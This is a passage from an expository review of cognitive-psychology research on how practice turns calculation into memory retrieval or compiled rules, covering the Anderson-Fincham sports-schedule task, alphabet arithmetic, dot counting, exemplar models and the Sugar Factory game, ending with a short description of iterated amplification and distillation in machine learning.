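A bend in the curve can be evidence that people changed methods, but it is little evidence of what the new method is. ACT-R also selects one rule at a time, so if a narrow rule such as IF the problem is 4 # 17, THEN answer 31 gradually took over from the general ones, the response times would be a mixture in ACT-R too. Remembering an answer and applying a compiled rule would both be fast, and neither would take longer for problems that had needed more steps to calculate. Logan and Anderson both built the power law into their theories, so the bend is a problem for the simplest version of each and doesn't favor either account of what people store.

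Rickard's transfer test is more informative. After the last practice session, the students solved practiced problems, new ones and reversed ones. In a reversed problem, someone who had practiced 4 # 17 = __ saw 4 # __ = 31. The students made errors on 2.4% of the practiced problems, 28.4% of the new ones and 25.0% of the reversed ones. They mostly went back to calculating on the new and reversed problems.

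Practice also sped up the calculation itself. Calculating took about 13,000 ms at the start of the experiment and about 8,000 ms on new problems at the test, so part of the gain was general. Rickard thought this might be because the students no longer had to consult the instruction sheet. On practiced problems, the time fell further, to 3,600 ms, shortly before the students stopped calculating the answers. This suggests that they had also become faster at the particular steps those problems required.

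Performance on practiced problems also got worse in the test. Retrieving their answers took about 2,000 ms, up from 1,200 ms at the end of practice, and people went back to calculating about a tenth of them. Neither theory predicts this. If seeing a familiar problem were enough to trigger retrieval, mixing in unfamiliar ones should not have mattered, unless it made people more cautious.

The poor results on reversed problems show the directional asymmetry that a compiled rule should produce. Instance theory can explain this asymmetry only by assuming that traces work in one direction. But Rickard's theory would also predict it, because the link in that theory is a memory that leads from the problem to the answer and not back. Directional asymmetry can therefore rule out two-way memories without showing that a person has learned a rule.

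## Days and hours: testing both accounts in one task

Rickard reversed only problems that his students had practiced, so one-way memories and compiled rules predicted the same result. A better test also includes new problems in both directions. People can't remember answers to problems they have never seen, so if they still do better in the practiced direction, they must have learned something more general than a set of answers.

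Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) reported three experiments of this kind in *The Role of Examples and Rules*. They tested whether the same people would both get faster on repeated problems and show directional asymmetry when problems were reversed. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for one effect at a time. Those who found the speedup concluded that people remember answers, while those who found the asymmetry concluded that people acquire rules.

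### Rules hidden in facts about sports

People first memorized eight facts, such as that skydiving practice was on Saturday at 5 and Monday at 4. The experimenters then explained that each fact was an example of a rule. In skydiving, the second session is always two days later and one hour earlier than the first. Each of the other seven sports had its own rule, which moved the day and the hour by one or two in either direction.

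On each trial, people saw a sport and the time of one session and had to work out the time of the other. For example, if the first skydiving session was on Friday at 3, the second was on Sunday at 2. People practiced going from the first session to the second for half of the sports, and in the opposite direction for the other half.

A person can find the answer in four ways. The first is analogy, which means recalling the memorized fact about skydiving, working out how its two times differ and applying the same difference to the new problem. After a few problems, they may remember the difference itself as a stated rule, "two days later and one hour earlier". This rule is a fact like any other, and it works equally well in both directions. A compiled rule is faster but works in only one direction, as in "IF the sport is skydiving and the second session is on a certain day and hour, THEN the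 first was two days before and one hour later". Finally, they may remember the answer to that exact example, which gives either time from the other but doesn't help with a different day or hour.

| | Practiced direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Example seen before | Analogy, stated rule, compiled rule, memory | Analogy, stated rule, memory |
| New example | Analogy, stated rule, compiled rule | Analogy, stated rule |

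If people use the fastest method available, reversing a new example should slow them down because they can no longer use the compiled rule, but reversing an example they remember should make no difference. Someone who uses only analogy or stated rules should be equally fast in all four cases.

Anderson and Jon Fincham introduced the task in 1994. In one of their experiments, people practiced four of the eight rules in a single direction, 40 times a day for three days. Taatgen and Wallach give the times for the fourth day: 8.9 seconds in the practiced direction, 10.9 seconds in reverse and 13 seconds for the four unpracticed rules. Practice on a rule saved 4.1 seconds in the practiced direction and about half as much in reverse. A compiled rule can explain only the half of the saving that was lost in reverse. The other half appeared in both directions but only for the practiced sports, as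 we would expect from a well-remembered stated rule.

The memorized facts may themselves have become easier to use in one direction. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, describe trials from 1994 that required no rule. People saw a sport with the two hours from its memorized fact and recalled the two days, or saw the days and recalled the hours. They developed no asymmetry, so they could go from hours to days as easily as from days to hours. But the rule trials required going from one session to the other, and memory might still be one-directional there.

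The same article also shows that the learning curves do little to distinguish the two accounts. Anderson's formula for strengthening, in which each use of a rule adds strength that gradually fades, also applies to facts. It fit the times for applying rules and for recalling facts about equally well, with the same rate of fading for both. A use sixteen rounds of practice ago counted for about 18% as much as a use one round ago. The formula can describe either a single trace that gets stronger or a race between separate traces, as in Logan's theory.

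### Two signs of learning

The first of the 1997 experiments lasted four days and had 28 participants. They practiced each rule 16 times a day in one direction, and each day the experimenters also began testing two more rules in reverse. A rule first tested in reverse on the fourth day had therefore already received 48 trials of one-way practice.

The asymmetry grew with one-way practice, and the growth was statistically reliable. On the last day, people were 0.39 seconds slower in reverse on rules they had first reversed on the third or fourth day, and their error rate was 2.8 percentage points higher. They showed almost no difference on rules they had been reversing since the first or second day. But direction had no reliable effect when Anderson and colleagues averaged over the days, using the rules that people were reversing for the first time.

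Each original fact also came up as a problem once a day. People answered these problems faster than other examples, presumably because they remembered the answers.

Fifteen of the participants reported after every trial whether they had used the original example or a rule. Even on the first day, when there was no sign of the expected asymmetry, they mostly reported rules. This fits the idea that they were using stated rules before they had compiled any. The reports are poor evidence, though, because one person reported using an example every time and another reported never using one, and the researchers found both implausible.

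The second experiment gave 22 people twice as much daily practice for five days. For each rule, a quarter of the trials used one particular example, and the rest used examples that repeated rarely if at all. Both signs of learning were now reliable. On rules they were reversing for the first time, people took 7.74 seconds on the repeated examples and 8.01 seconds on the others, with error rates of 4.1% and 5.1%. The asymmetry appeared around the third day, after about 64 trials in one direction.

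On the last day, all eight rules came up in both directions:

| | Practiced direction | Reverse direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated example | 6.14 s | 6.51 s | 0.37 s |
| Other examples | 6.67 s | 6.93 s | 0.26 s |

The repeated examples should have had the smaller asymmetry, since people could remember those answers in either direction. Instead their asymmetry was slightly larger, though not reliably so. Anderson and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that people often used rules even on the repeated examples. That may be true, but even occasional use of memory should have reduced the asymmetry somewhat. The experiment had 22 people, which may have been too few to detect the reduction.

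At the end of the experiment, people tried to recall the facts they had memorized on the first day. They failed on 37.2% of them, although by then they were making errors on only 3.0% of the problems. Forgetting more facts did not seem to increase errors, since the half of the group that had forgotten more made 2.4% errors and the other half 3.7%, which is not a reliable difference. (In the third experiment, people forgot 36.7% of the facts while making 3.3% errors.) People had therefore stopped depending on analogy to the original facts, at least for many of the sports. They may not have compiled a rule, though, since a person can forget the skydiving fact and still remember "two days later and one hour earlier".

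An asymmetry of a few tenths of a second is small for a task that takes more than six seconds. Fincham and Anderson (1999), in *The Roles of Modeling, Microanalysis and Response Strategy*, re-examined records of people's mouse clicks and found that averaging had hidden part of the asymmetry. People had to both copy the time on the screen and enter the answer, and the order in which they did this varied. Sixteen people always copied the given time first, and they were about 470 milliseconds faster in the practiced direction. Eight others came to fill in the boxes from left to right, whichever time they had to work out, and they showed no asymmetry.

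For those who copied first, nearly all of the 470 milliseconds came before the third click, when they entered the day they had just worked out. A compiled rule should save time at exactly this point. But the same click also required moving the mouse across the screen, and for each sport people had practiced that movement mostly in one direction. Most of the people who worked from left to right had changed to that order during the experiment. Fincham and Anderson argue that this inconsistency kept these people from compiling rules, a reasonable explanation but one made after the fact.

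### Training on a few examples or many

Anderson and colleagues suspected that mixing repeated and new examples had affected how people approached the task, so in the third experiment they divided 45 people into three groups of 15. The repeated group practiced only two examples of each rule for all five days. The varied group practiced on changing examples. In the mixed group, half of the trials for each rule used a single example and the other half used changing examples.

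This time the asymmetry was smaller for repeated examples, at about 0.1 seconds compared with 0.3 seconds for the others. But the reduction was reliable only in the error rates, and by the last day the two asymmetries were nearly the same, at 0.31 and 0.37 seconds. The three experiments together provide good evidence of asymmetry and of a benefit from repetition, but only weak evidence that remembered examples are free of the asymmetry.

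On changing examples, the mixed group made errors on 7.7% of problems in the practiced direction and 10.3% in reverse, while the varied group made errors on fewer than 4% in either. Some of the mixed group's wrong answers contained the hour from the repeated example. The mixed group made this mistake reliably more often than the repeated group confused the hours of its two examples. People in the mixed group seem to have sometimes recalled the familiar answer and given it without checking that it fit the problem.

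After five days of training, all three groups took the same final test. It used only new examples, in both directions:

| Training | Time on new examples | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 11.19 s | 10.1% |
| Varied | 9.58 s | 4.0% |
| Mixed | 9.00 s | 4.5% |

During training, the repeated group was faster than the varied group on newly reversed rules, averaging about 9.3 seconds to the varied group's 10.3. In the final test, which used new examples, the varied group was faster. We would expect this if the repeated group had partly been remembering answers during training, since those answers were no use on new examples.

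The statistical support is modest. An overall comparison of the three groups' times fell just short of significance, and their errors did not differ reliably. A planned comparison of the repeated group with the average of the other two showed a reliable difference in time but not in errors. The repeated group made more than twice as many errors as either of the others, but individuals varied so much that chance could account for it. Because the reliable time difference comes from pooling the varied and mixed groups, it does not by itself establish the gap of 1.6 seconds between repeated and varied training.

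Practicing the same examples made the repeated group slower on new ones, but they still got about 90% of them right. They had practiced each rule on only two examples, so most of the days and hours in the final test were new to them for that sport. With few answers to remember, they must have been using analogy or a stated rule. The mixed group did at least as well as the varied group, despite having half as many trials with changing examples. These results suggest that the problem with repeated training was too little variety and that adding repetition to varied practice did no harm, though the groups were small.

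Rabinowitz and Goldberg had found a similar but much clearer result in 1995 with alphabet arithmetic. *Modeling Speed-up and Transfer of Declarative and Procedural Knowledge* (Johnson, Wang and Zhang, 1998) describes their two experiments. In both, everyone completed 432 trials of addition problems such as A + 2 = C. One group practiced 12 problems 36 times each, and the other practiced 72 problems six times each.

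| Training | Time at end of training | Time on new additions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 problems, 36 times each | 1,294 ms | 2,858 ms |
| 72 problems, 6 times each | 2,463 ms | 2,427 ms |

The people who practiced 12 problems became almost twice as fast on them as the people who practiced 72 problems were on theirs, but they took more than twice as long on new ones. The group that practiced 72 problems did not slow down on new ones. They had apparently kept counting and become better at it, which fits the later finding of Campbell and colleagues that practice in counting carries over to other problems.

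The fast group might have remembered its 12 answers, but it might also have compiled 12 narrow rules, such as IF the problem is A + 2, THEN answer C. The second experiment tested this by training new people in the same way and then giving them subtractions made from their additions, such as C - 2 = A. A narrow rule for addition does not help with these, but a memory of the whole problem should. People who had practiced 12 problems took 4,557 ms on the subtractions, and those who had practiced 72 took 7,689 ms.

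This favors memory, but 4.6 seconds is slow for people who could answer the original additions in little more than one. If a memory works equally well in both directions, reversing the problem shouldn't add three seconds. Johnson and colleagues therefore ran a variant of the experiment with 42 students and asked them how they had solved the problems. Of those who had practiced 12 additions, 70% said they recalled additions and turned them around, but 15% only counted backward, so the slow average partly reflects people who were not using memory. A couple of students also said they had worked out a few subtractions before they noticed the connection. Of the students who had practiced 72 additions, only 5% reported recalling and reversing them.

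### When memories work in only one direction

If people must notice that a problem is the reverse of a familiar one, the benefit of practice should depend on how the test presents the problem. Laitusis and Rabinowitz (1997), in *Skill Acquisition and the Problems of Transfer*, mixed the 12 reversed problems with 24 unrelated subtractions, and the benefit of practicing the corresponding 12 additions largely disappeared. The benefit returned when the reversed problems appeared by themselves. In a further study with mixed problems, telling people that some of the subtractions were reversals reduced their errors but did not make them faster.

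This suggests another explanation for Rickard's result with pound arithmetic. He also mixed reversed problems with new ones, and his students mostly went back to calculating. Some of them may have had memories they could have used in reverse but never tried to.

Other memories seem to work in only one direction, even after a great deal of practice. Rickard and Bourne (1996), in *Some Tests of an Identical Elements Model of Basic Arithmetic Skills*, gave 24 students 90 rounds of practice on ordinary multiplication and division. Practice on 4 × 7 made them no better at 4 × __ = 28 than at problems they had not practiced, but they did almost as well when the numbers were swapped to make 7 × 4. Rickard and Bourne assume that adults remember the answers to such problems, and conclude that people store a multiplication and the matching division separately.

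This is the most serious challenge to using directional asymmetry as a sign of rules. Anderson could reply that 90 rounds of practice are enough to compile a rule such as IF the problem is 4 × 7, THEN answer 28. But if we call any one-way knowledge a rule, asymmetry becomes part of the definition and can no longer be evidence that people have rules rather than memories.

Experiments on memory for words suggest that whether practice in one direction helps in the other depends on what people store and how. Practicing recall of one word in a pair from the other also helps with the reverse. Pan, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Does test-enhanced learning transfer for triple associates?*, found little or no such benefit with groups of three words. People who practiced recalling the third word from the first two were hardly any better at recalling the first from the other two. A fact about skydiving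 links a sport with two times, so it resembles the groups of three more than the pairs.

The result can change if people link the three parts from the start. Pickering, Henderson and Horner (2021), in *Retrieval practice transfer effects for multielement event triplets*, asked people to picture an animal, a place and an object interacting in one vivid scene. People then practiced recalling one pair from a third of the scenes, and saw one pair again, without trying to recall it, from another third. Two days later, they remembered the other pairs from both sets of scenes better than pairs from scenes they had not reviewed, and the two kinds of review helped about equally. These experiments measured memory for words rather than response speed, so they bear only indirectly on automaticity. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a stored instance will always work in both directions.

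Anderson and colleagues knew that memories might be one-way, so they considered asymmetry on new examples the strongest evidence for rules. But in their experiments a "new" example was usually a new combination of a familiar day and a familiar hour. Because there are only seven days in a week, someone who practices a rule on 160 varied examples will meet each starting day about 23 times. If people store days and hours separately, as they do in Taatgen and Wallach's model of the task, they can remember that skydiving goes from Saturday to Monday and from 5 to 4, and combine these two memories to answer a new example. One-way memories like these would produce an asymmetry on new examples without any compiled rule.

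Leaving some days out of training would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who has practiced the skydiving rule only with sessions starting Monday through Thursday has no stored answer for Friday, but a compiled rule would also cover Friday. An asymmetry on the untrained days would be much better evidence for rules.

### Four overlapping stages

Anderson and colleagues concluded that learning the task involves four overlapping stages. People begin by analogy to the facts they have memorized. After a few problems they can state the rule, and after around 50 uses in one direction they have compiled it. If particular examples repeat, people eventually remember the answers. In this account, the stated and compiled rules serve as Logan's initial algorithm, except that they get faster even when no example repeats. The remembered answers correspond to his instances, which take over at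 the end.

This describes the results better than either theory does alone. An instance theory with two-way memories and an unchanging algorithm can't explain an asymmetry that grows with practice. If people moved only from examples to rules, they should not have been faster on repeated examples than on others. The researchers concluded that no theory with a single learning mechanism is plausible, which seems right for this task.

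The combined account is also much harder to refute than either of its parts. It can explain asymmetry without a benefit from repetition as the use of compiled rules, and a benefit from repetition without asymmetry as the remembering of answers. If people show both signs, they are doing some of each, and if they show neither, they are still using analogy or stated rules. An asymmetry as large on well-remembered examples as on new ones would be harder to explain. The second experiment produced that result, and the last day of the third came close to it. Anderson and colleagues could accommodate both findings by saying that the stages overlap. Two years later, Fincham and Anderson described the four stages as unordered too, which makes them a list of methods rather than a sequence.

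Computer models of Rabinowitz and Goldberg's experiments have the same weakness. Rabinowitz and Goldberg argued that their results contradicted ACT-R, in which a fact has no effect until a rule retrieves it. Trafton, in *Alphabet Arithmetic and ACT-R*, answered with a simple ACT-R model that reproduced the pattern for new additions, and Johnson and colleagues then built one model for both experiments. But Johnson and colleagues gave their model a ready-made rule for turning a remembered addition into a subtraction. They also adjusted four settings, and had to choose values that made the model retrieve answers from memory after repeated practice but keep counting after varied practice. The models show that ACT-R is compatible with the results, not that it predicted them. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the experiments could not settle whether a fact needs a rule to have an effect.

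The combined account makes one clear prediction about training. Practice on a few repeated examples should make people fast on those examples and slow on others, while varied practice should give them a slower but more general skill. Rabinowitz and Goldberg's results strongly support this prediction, and the final test with days and hours supports it less strongly. But Logan's theory makes the same prediction if the initial algorithm can improve with practice, so these results are not evidence for compilation in particular. A stricter test would use one experiment to estimate how long each method takes and how quickly people learn it, then use those estimates unchanged to predict the results of another experiment, as Taatgen and Wallach did with this task.

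## Sugar Factory and dot counting: when stored cases generalize

In the 1988 version of Logan's theory, a memory helps only with the exact problem that produced it. Someone who has counted the same seven dots a hundred times gets no help from those memories if a single dot moves slightly. The theory therefore doesn't let memories help with new problems in an obvious way, through similarity to old ones.

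Researchers who study categorization had already worked out how stored cases could generalize. In their models, people store individual members of a category, called exemplars, and classify a new object by its similarity to them. An exemplar is much the same as one of Logan's instances. In 1997 Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri combined classification by similarity with Logan's race between traces in their exemplar-based random walk model.

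### Retrieval by similarity

Palmeri, in *An Exemplar-Based Random Walk Model of Perceptual Categorization*, treats each stored case as a point in a psychological space, where distance represents how different two objects seem. Similarity falls as distance grows, and *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (Nosofsky, 1988) gives the formula:

s = e^(-d)

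Here d is the distance between the new object and a stored one. Identical objects have a similarity of 1, and the similarity drops to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The distance is the sum of the differences on each feature, so the similarities on separate features multiply. If two objects have a similarity of 0.37 in both shape and size, their overall similarity is only 0.14. A stored object therefore has much influence only if it resembles the new one on every feature that matters.

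In the race, similar traces tend to come to mind sooner. Suppose a person has seen one pattern of seven dots ten times, and a perfectly matching trace takes 1,000 ms to retrieve on average. A trace with similarity s is retrieved at s times the rate. If retrieval times follow an exponential distribution, the first trace arrives after an average of 1,000 ms divided by the sum of the similarities:

| Distance from the old pattern | Similarity of each trace | Sum for ten traces | Average time to first retrieval |
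|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 ms |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 272 ms |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 739 ms |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2,009 ms |

If counting the dots takes two seconds, memory is much faster than counting when the distance is 1, but no faster when it is 3. Logan's original theory is equivalent to the first row of the table, with similarity set to zero in all the other rows.

Once traces of different patterns can enter the race, they may disagree. Suppose the new pattern is at a distance of 1 from the seven-dot pattern and 2 from an eight-dot pattern, also seen ten times. The first trace retrieved then has a 73% chance of being a seven-dot trace. In Logan's race, that trace would determine the answer. In the random walk, each trace retrieved moves a running tally one step toward its own answer, and the person responds when one answer is far enough ahead. If the person waits for a lead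 of three, the chance of answering "seven" rises to 95%, but reaching that lead takes about six retrievals on average. The model therefore predicts errors as well as response times. Nosofsky and Alfonso-Reese (1999), in *Effects of similarity and practice on speeded classification response times and accuracies*, found that it fit both closely for individual objects, based on each object's position in the space and how much practice people had had.

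Even when no item repeats, people can still retrieve stored cases that resemble the new one. Donald Homa and colleagues trained people on dot patterns that never repeated, and argued that the results severely challenged exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky (2022), in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat*, offer an explanation of those results that uses only stored cases. Learning from varied practice is therefore weaker evidence for a general procedure than it first appears.

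### Counting dots

Dot counting is a good task for studying near matches because an experimenter can alter a pattern by any amount without changing the right answer. People see between six and eleven scattered dots and report how many there are. At first, each extra dot adds to the response time. After enough practice on the same patterns, people answer as quickly for eleven dots as for six.

Speelman and Shadbolt (2018), in *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, showed 34 people six dot patterns 90 times each in under an hour. In the first of five phases, each additional dot added 230 ms to the response time. By the third phase it added 66 ms, and this did not reliably fall any further. The experimenters had told half the people in advance that the patterns would repeat. This made no reliable difference, although the data were too weak to rule out a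 small one.

In 1997, Palmeri used dot counting to test whether this speed extends to unpracticed patterns. After training, people were fast on new patterns that closely resembled the old ones, and they slowed gradually as the resemblance decreased, which is what the similarity formula predicts.

Palmeri also varied how much the practiced items resembled one another. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Multiple Memory Systems During Category Learning* reports that people reached automaticity notably sooner when items with the same answer were alike than when items with different answers were alike. The article attributes the slower learning to the need to discover a rule. The random walk can also explain it without a rule. If a seven-dot pattern looks like an eight-dot pattern, their traces push the tally in opposite directions, and either answer takes longer to get ahead.

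*Subitizing and similarity* (Logan and Zbrodoff, 2003) found that the similarity between random patterns is enough to identify the number of dots when there are one to three, but not when there are four to ten. Three dots nearly always form some kind of triangle, whereas seven can form many different shapes. A person could therefore use remembered patterns to recognize three dots in an arrangement they have never seen, which may be why people recognize such small numbers at a glance. With seven dots, a remembered pattern helps only when the new one is very similar, so similarity can't make a person fast at counting dots in general.

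### The Sugar Factory

Stored cases are more useful when similar problems have similar answers. This is true of Sugar Factory, a computer game that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent introduced in 1984. The player runs a factory by deciding how many workers to employ on each trial, and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. The player doesn't know that the computer uses this equation:

production = 2 × workers - previous production + noise

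The equation uses units of hundreds of workers and thousands of tons of sugar. Both values run from 1 to 12, and the computer replaces any result outside that range with the nearest limit. The noise is -1, 0 or +1, with equal probability.

The factory is confusing to run because the previous output is subtracted when the next one is calculated. Ignoring the noise, a player who has reached 9,000 tons and employs 600 workers gets (2 × 6) - 9 = 3, or 3,000 tons. Keeping 600 workers then gives 12 - 3 = 9, so production swings back to 9,000 tons even though the workforce hasn't changed. The best move is always to set the workforce, in hundreds, halfway between current production and the target, both in thousands of tons. For a target of 9,000 tons, that means 900 workers when production is at 9,000 tons and 600 when it is at 3,000.

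Because of the noise, experimenters count any result within 1,000 tons of the target as a hit. Choosing at random produces about 5 hits in 40 trials. A player who knew the rule could expect about 33. The halfway move always succeeds when current production is an odd number, but only two times in three when it is even, because the halfway point then falls between two permitted workforces. Real players do much better than chance but much worse than a player who knew the rule would. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey report that 20 people averaged 8.2 hits in their first 40 trials and 13.0 in the next 40.

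Players also have trouble explaining how they do it. William Stanley and colleagues asked people learning such control tasks to give complete instructions after every block of ten trials, and had other people follow the transcribed instructions. These helped only if they came at least four blocks after the learners' own performance had improved.

In 1995 Zoltán Dienes and Richard Fahey proposed that players use a look-up table of moves that have worked. They tested this by stopping the game, presenting separate situations, such as 400 workers and 8,000 tons, and asking players for the next move. Players did better than chance only in situations where they had already made a successful move, and they tended to make that move again. Their knowledge extended to situations within 1,000 tons of an old one and hardly any further.

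In the later experiment, 20 people showed the same difference. They made correct moves 26% of the time at production levels they had met and 7% of the time at new ones. The 7% figure is based on few answers, because after 80 trials most people had met most of the 12 levels. Dienes and Fahey also asked people which levels they recognized. People who had found a good move for a level were no more likely to repeat it if they recognized the level than if they didn't. People seem to use stored cases to choose moves even when they can't recall those cases, which would explain why their instructions were so poor.

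### Two models made of stored cases

Dienes and Fahey based a computer model on Logan's theory, and Taatgen and Wallach later built a competing one in ACT-R. Both models start with the habits that account for 86% of people's first ten moves. A player starts with 700 to 900 workers, adds up to 200 if production is too low, removes up to 200 if it is too high, and otherwise stays close to the previous number. These habits are the initial algorithm, and stored cases gradually replace them.

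| | Dienes and Fahey | Taatgen and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| What the model stores | Moves that brought production within 1,000 tons of the target | Every move and its result |
| Which case it uses | The winner of a race among cases within 1,000 tons | The most active case, after a penalty for any mismatch |
| Initial habits | Ready-made traces | Production rules |
| Identical cases | Separate traces | A single trace |

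The ACT-R model searches for a case with the present level of production and the desired result. It can settle for an imperfect match, but subtracts a penalty from that case's activation:

penalty = M × the sum of (1 - similarity) over the features compared

M is a fixed setting, and the similarity of two numbers is the smaller divided by the larger. Suppose production is at 2,000 tons and the model has stored a case in which 500 workers raised it from 1,000 to 8,000. The starting levels have a similarity of 1/2, and the stored result of 8,000 and the target of 9,000 have a similarity of 8/9. The penalty is M × (0.50 + 0.11), or 0.61M. If no other case ends up more active, the model sets the workforce at 500. The equation then gives 10 - 2 = 8, or 8,000 tons before noise, which is close enough to count as reaching the target.

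Borrowing a move from a similar case works because the equation is smooth: if the previous output differs from the remembered one by 1,000 tons, the same workforce gives a result that differs by only 1,000 tons. The model's similarity measure fits this imperfectly. It scores 1,000 and 2,000 as far less alike than 11,000 and 12,000, although borrowing a move is equally safe in both cases.

Taatgen and Wallach object that Dienes and Fahey's model stores near misses as successes, although nobody had told the players that near misses counted. Dienes and Fahey could not just drop such assumptions, because their model performed worse than people when it stored every move, and repeated its earlier choices more consistently than people did when it used only exact matches. Taatgen and Wallach's ACT-R model can store failures because it searches for moves by their result, so a move that led to 3,000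 tons is seldom retrieved when the target is 9,000.

The two models fit Dienes and Fahey's data about equally well. The ACT-R model scored slightly too many hits in the first half of the game, and the other model scored slightly too few in the second. Both reproduced people's tendency to repeat successful moves. Taatgen and Wallach prefer their ACT-R model because it needs fewer special assumptions. This is reasonable, though the model also takes many general assumptions from ACT-R.

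The tie also means the game can't show how memory stores repeated cases. Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen point out in *ACT-R Symposium* that the Dienes and Fahey model keeps multiple copies of a case, as Logan's theory requires, while ACT-R keeps only one. Stored cases are enough to explain how people run the factory, whether or not each encounter is stored separately.

### Playing and watching

Taatgen and Wallach then tried their model on new data. Twenty students played 40 trials, and another twenty each watched a recording of one player's trials. Both groups then played 40 trials. If active players test ideas about how the factory works, they should learn more about the rule than people who only watch.

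The players averaged 10.2 hits in the second block and the watchers 9.5, which is not a reliable difference. The watchers had learned something, since they scored 5.0 hits in their first 20 trials, compared with 3.65 for the players in theirs. Berry found in 1991 that people learned nothing by watching this game, but in that experiment the experimenter typed the moves. Taatgen and Wallach's watchers pressed a button to see each move, which may have kept their attention on the task.

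For each student, Taatgen and Wallach loaded the model with the 40 cases that student had produced or watched, then ran it on the second block. Its scores were well within the students' range. The model contained no information about the equation, so 40 stored cases and a few starting habits are enough to double the chance score.

At the end, the students saw pairs of production levels and had to say how many workers would lead from one to the other. They were right on about 31% of the pairs they had seen before and 21% of new ones. The model showed a similar gap, though its overall accuracy was slightly higher. Someone who had worked out the equation should have done equally well on both kinds of pairs.

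Stored cases might also explain why, in Berry and Broadbent's earlier work, people who got better at running the factory did not get better at answering questions about it. Taatgen and Wallach suggest that good players stay near the target and so see few different situations, while poor players move across the whole range and store more cases they can use to answer questions. The idea is plausible, but among their own students, those who knew more about the old pairs also tended to be better players, with a correlation of 0.42.

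### How the task decides

Taatgen and Wallach argue that the structure of the task determines whether people learn cases or rules. In ACT-R, several ways of learning compete, and the one that improves performance most comes to dominate. People should depend on cases when there are few possible cases and the rule is hard to find, as in Sugar Factory. They should depend on rules when there are too many cases to learn and the rule is easy to see, though many tasks allow both kinds of learning.

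The clearest evidence for this comes from Dienes and Fahey. Forty-eight people tried to keep a computer character called Ellis at a "polite" level of friendliness by choosing how friendly to be themselves. In one version, Ellis was two points less friendly on a 12-point scale than the person had just been, give or take a point of noise. In the other, Ellis responded in the same way to how friendly the person had been one turn earlier. The best strategy in both versions was always to choose "friendly". They differed only in the delay, which makes the connection harder to notice.

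People given the first version did well in situations they had never seen, and a model that learned rules fit their behavior. People given the delayed version did no better in new situations than they would have without practice, and a look-up table fit their behavior. Dienes and Fahey add that this may hold only for short practice, because people who practice longer acquire more knowledge they can state.

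The day-and-hour task makes the rules easy to see, since the instructions tell people that the sports facts are examples of rules. Taatgen and Wallach modeled it with the four methods described earlier and gave each its own costs:

| Method | Time needed | Extra knowledge needed for the days or hours of one sport |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | High | None |
| Stated rule | Medium | One stated rule |
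| Compiled rule | Low | Two production rules for each direction |
| Remembered answer | Very low | Seven to nine cases |

The model stores a case every time it solves a problem, but forming a stated rule takes extra effort. Near matches don't help here, because an answer that is one day off is wrong. In the simulation, many of the cases faded overnight, so the model began the second day relying more on rules. There were fewer rules than cases, so each rule had received more practice and faded less. With more training, the model again came to rely more on remembered answers.

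Taatgen and Wallach chose the model's settings to fit one experiment and kept them for two others. The model correctly predicted that directional asymmetry would grow with practice, then shrink on the fifth day of the longest experiment as remembered answers took over. It predicted the size of the effect less accurately. In the first experiment, the model took 8.4 seconds in the practiced direction, 9.3 in reverse and 16 on unpracticed rules. It therefore lost about an eighth of its gain from practice when a rule was reversed, while people lost about half. Compiled rules seem to account for more of people's learning than of the model's, unless some of people's memories also work in only one direction.

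Comparing Sugar Factory with the sports task is a weak test of the thesis by itself, because the two differ in their instructions and in whether an approximate answer counts, as well as in how visible the rule is. The test could also be circular if researchers call a rule obscure only after people have failed to learn it. The two versions of Ellis avoid most of these problems, and more pairs of tasks like them would be useful.

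### New problems that old cases can't solve

Success on new problems doesn't prove that a person has learned a rule, though people often treat it as proof. In Sugar Factory, a player who has never been at 2,000 tons can make a good move there by copying one from 1,000 tons, just as a neural network may be able to interpolate between its training examples.

A better test uses a problem where the nearest stored case gives the wrong answer. Suppose a player has kept production between 7,000 and 11,000 tons, and it then falls to 1,000. The nearest case the player remembers might be one where employing 800 workers raised production from 7,000 tons to 9,000. Employing 800 workers now would send production to the upper limit of 12,000. Adding workers, the player's initial habit when production is low, would not help either. The right move is to cut the workforce to 500, and a player who makes such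 moves reliably must know something close to the rule.

Changing the target would also distinguish the two case-based models. If the player now had to produce 4,000 tons, a model that had stored only successes at 9,000 tons would have few useful cases. The ACT-R model also stores its failures, some of which will have produced 4,000 tons.

The parts of the new problem also have to be very different from those of the old ones. Otherwise a person can put the answer together from separate memories, as with the familiar days and hours in the sports task.

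Someone who mistakenly gives an old problem's answer to a very similar new one may still know the rule. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2023) reports that old items can sway people's answers even when they have a rule to follow, if the new item looks very much like an old one. Problems that differ greatly from the old ones avoid this difficulty because the old cases have little influence on the answers. The experimenter still has to time the answers, since someone who takes three seconds to correctly report eleven dots in an unfamiliar pattern has probably counted them.

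## Distilling an amplified procedure into direct answers

People build up stored cases by doing a task themselves, whereas in distillation the trainers choose the cases. The trainers also choose whether to show the student network only the teacher's answers or the steps as well, and this choice strongly affects what the student learns.

### One round of amplification

Iterated amplification uses the model to create its own teacher. Christiano and colleagues tried it on tasks such as following a permutation, a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a different number in the same range. Suppose the question is where you end up if you start at 1 and apply the rule 12 times. One round works like this:

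1. A coordinator, who may be a person or a program, splits the question in half and asks a copy of the model where six applications lead from 1. Suppose the copy answers 40.
2. The coordinator asks another copy where six applications lead from 40. Suppose it answers 9.
3. The coordinator combines the two results and gives 9 as the answer to the original question.
4. The trainers add this question and answer to the training data, so that the model learns to reply "9" at once.

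The coordinator splits each question only once, and the copies answer their halves directly. This helps only if the model can already handle six applications. At the start of training the model answers at random, so the coordinator gets correct answers only for two or three applications, which it can work out by looking up the rule. Once the model has learned those, the coordinator can combine its answers to cover four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and eventually up to 63.

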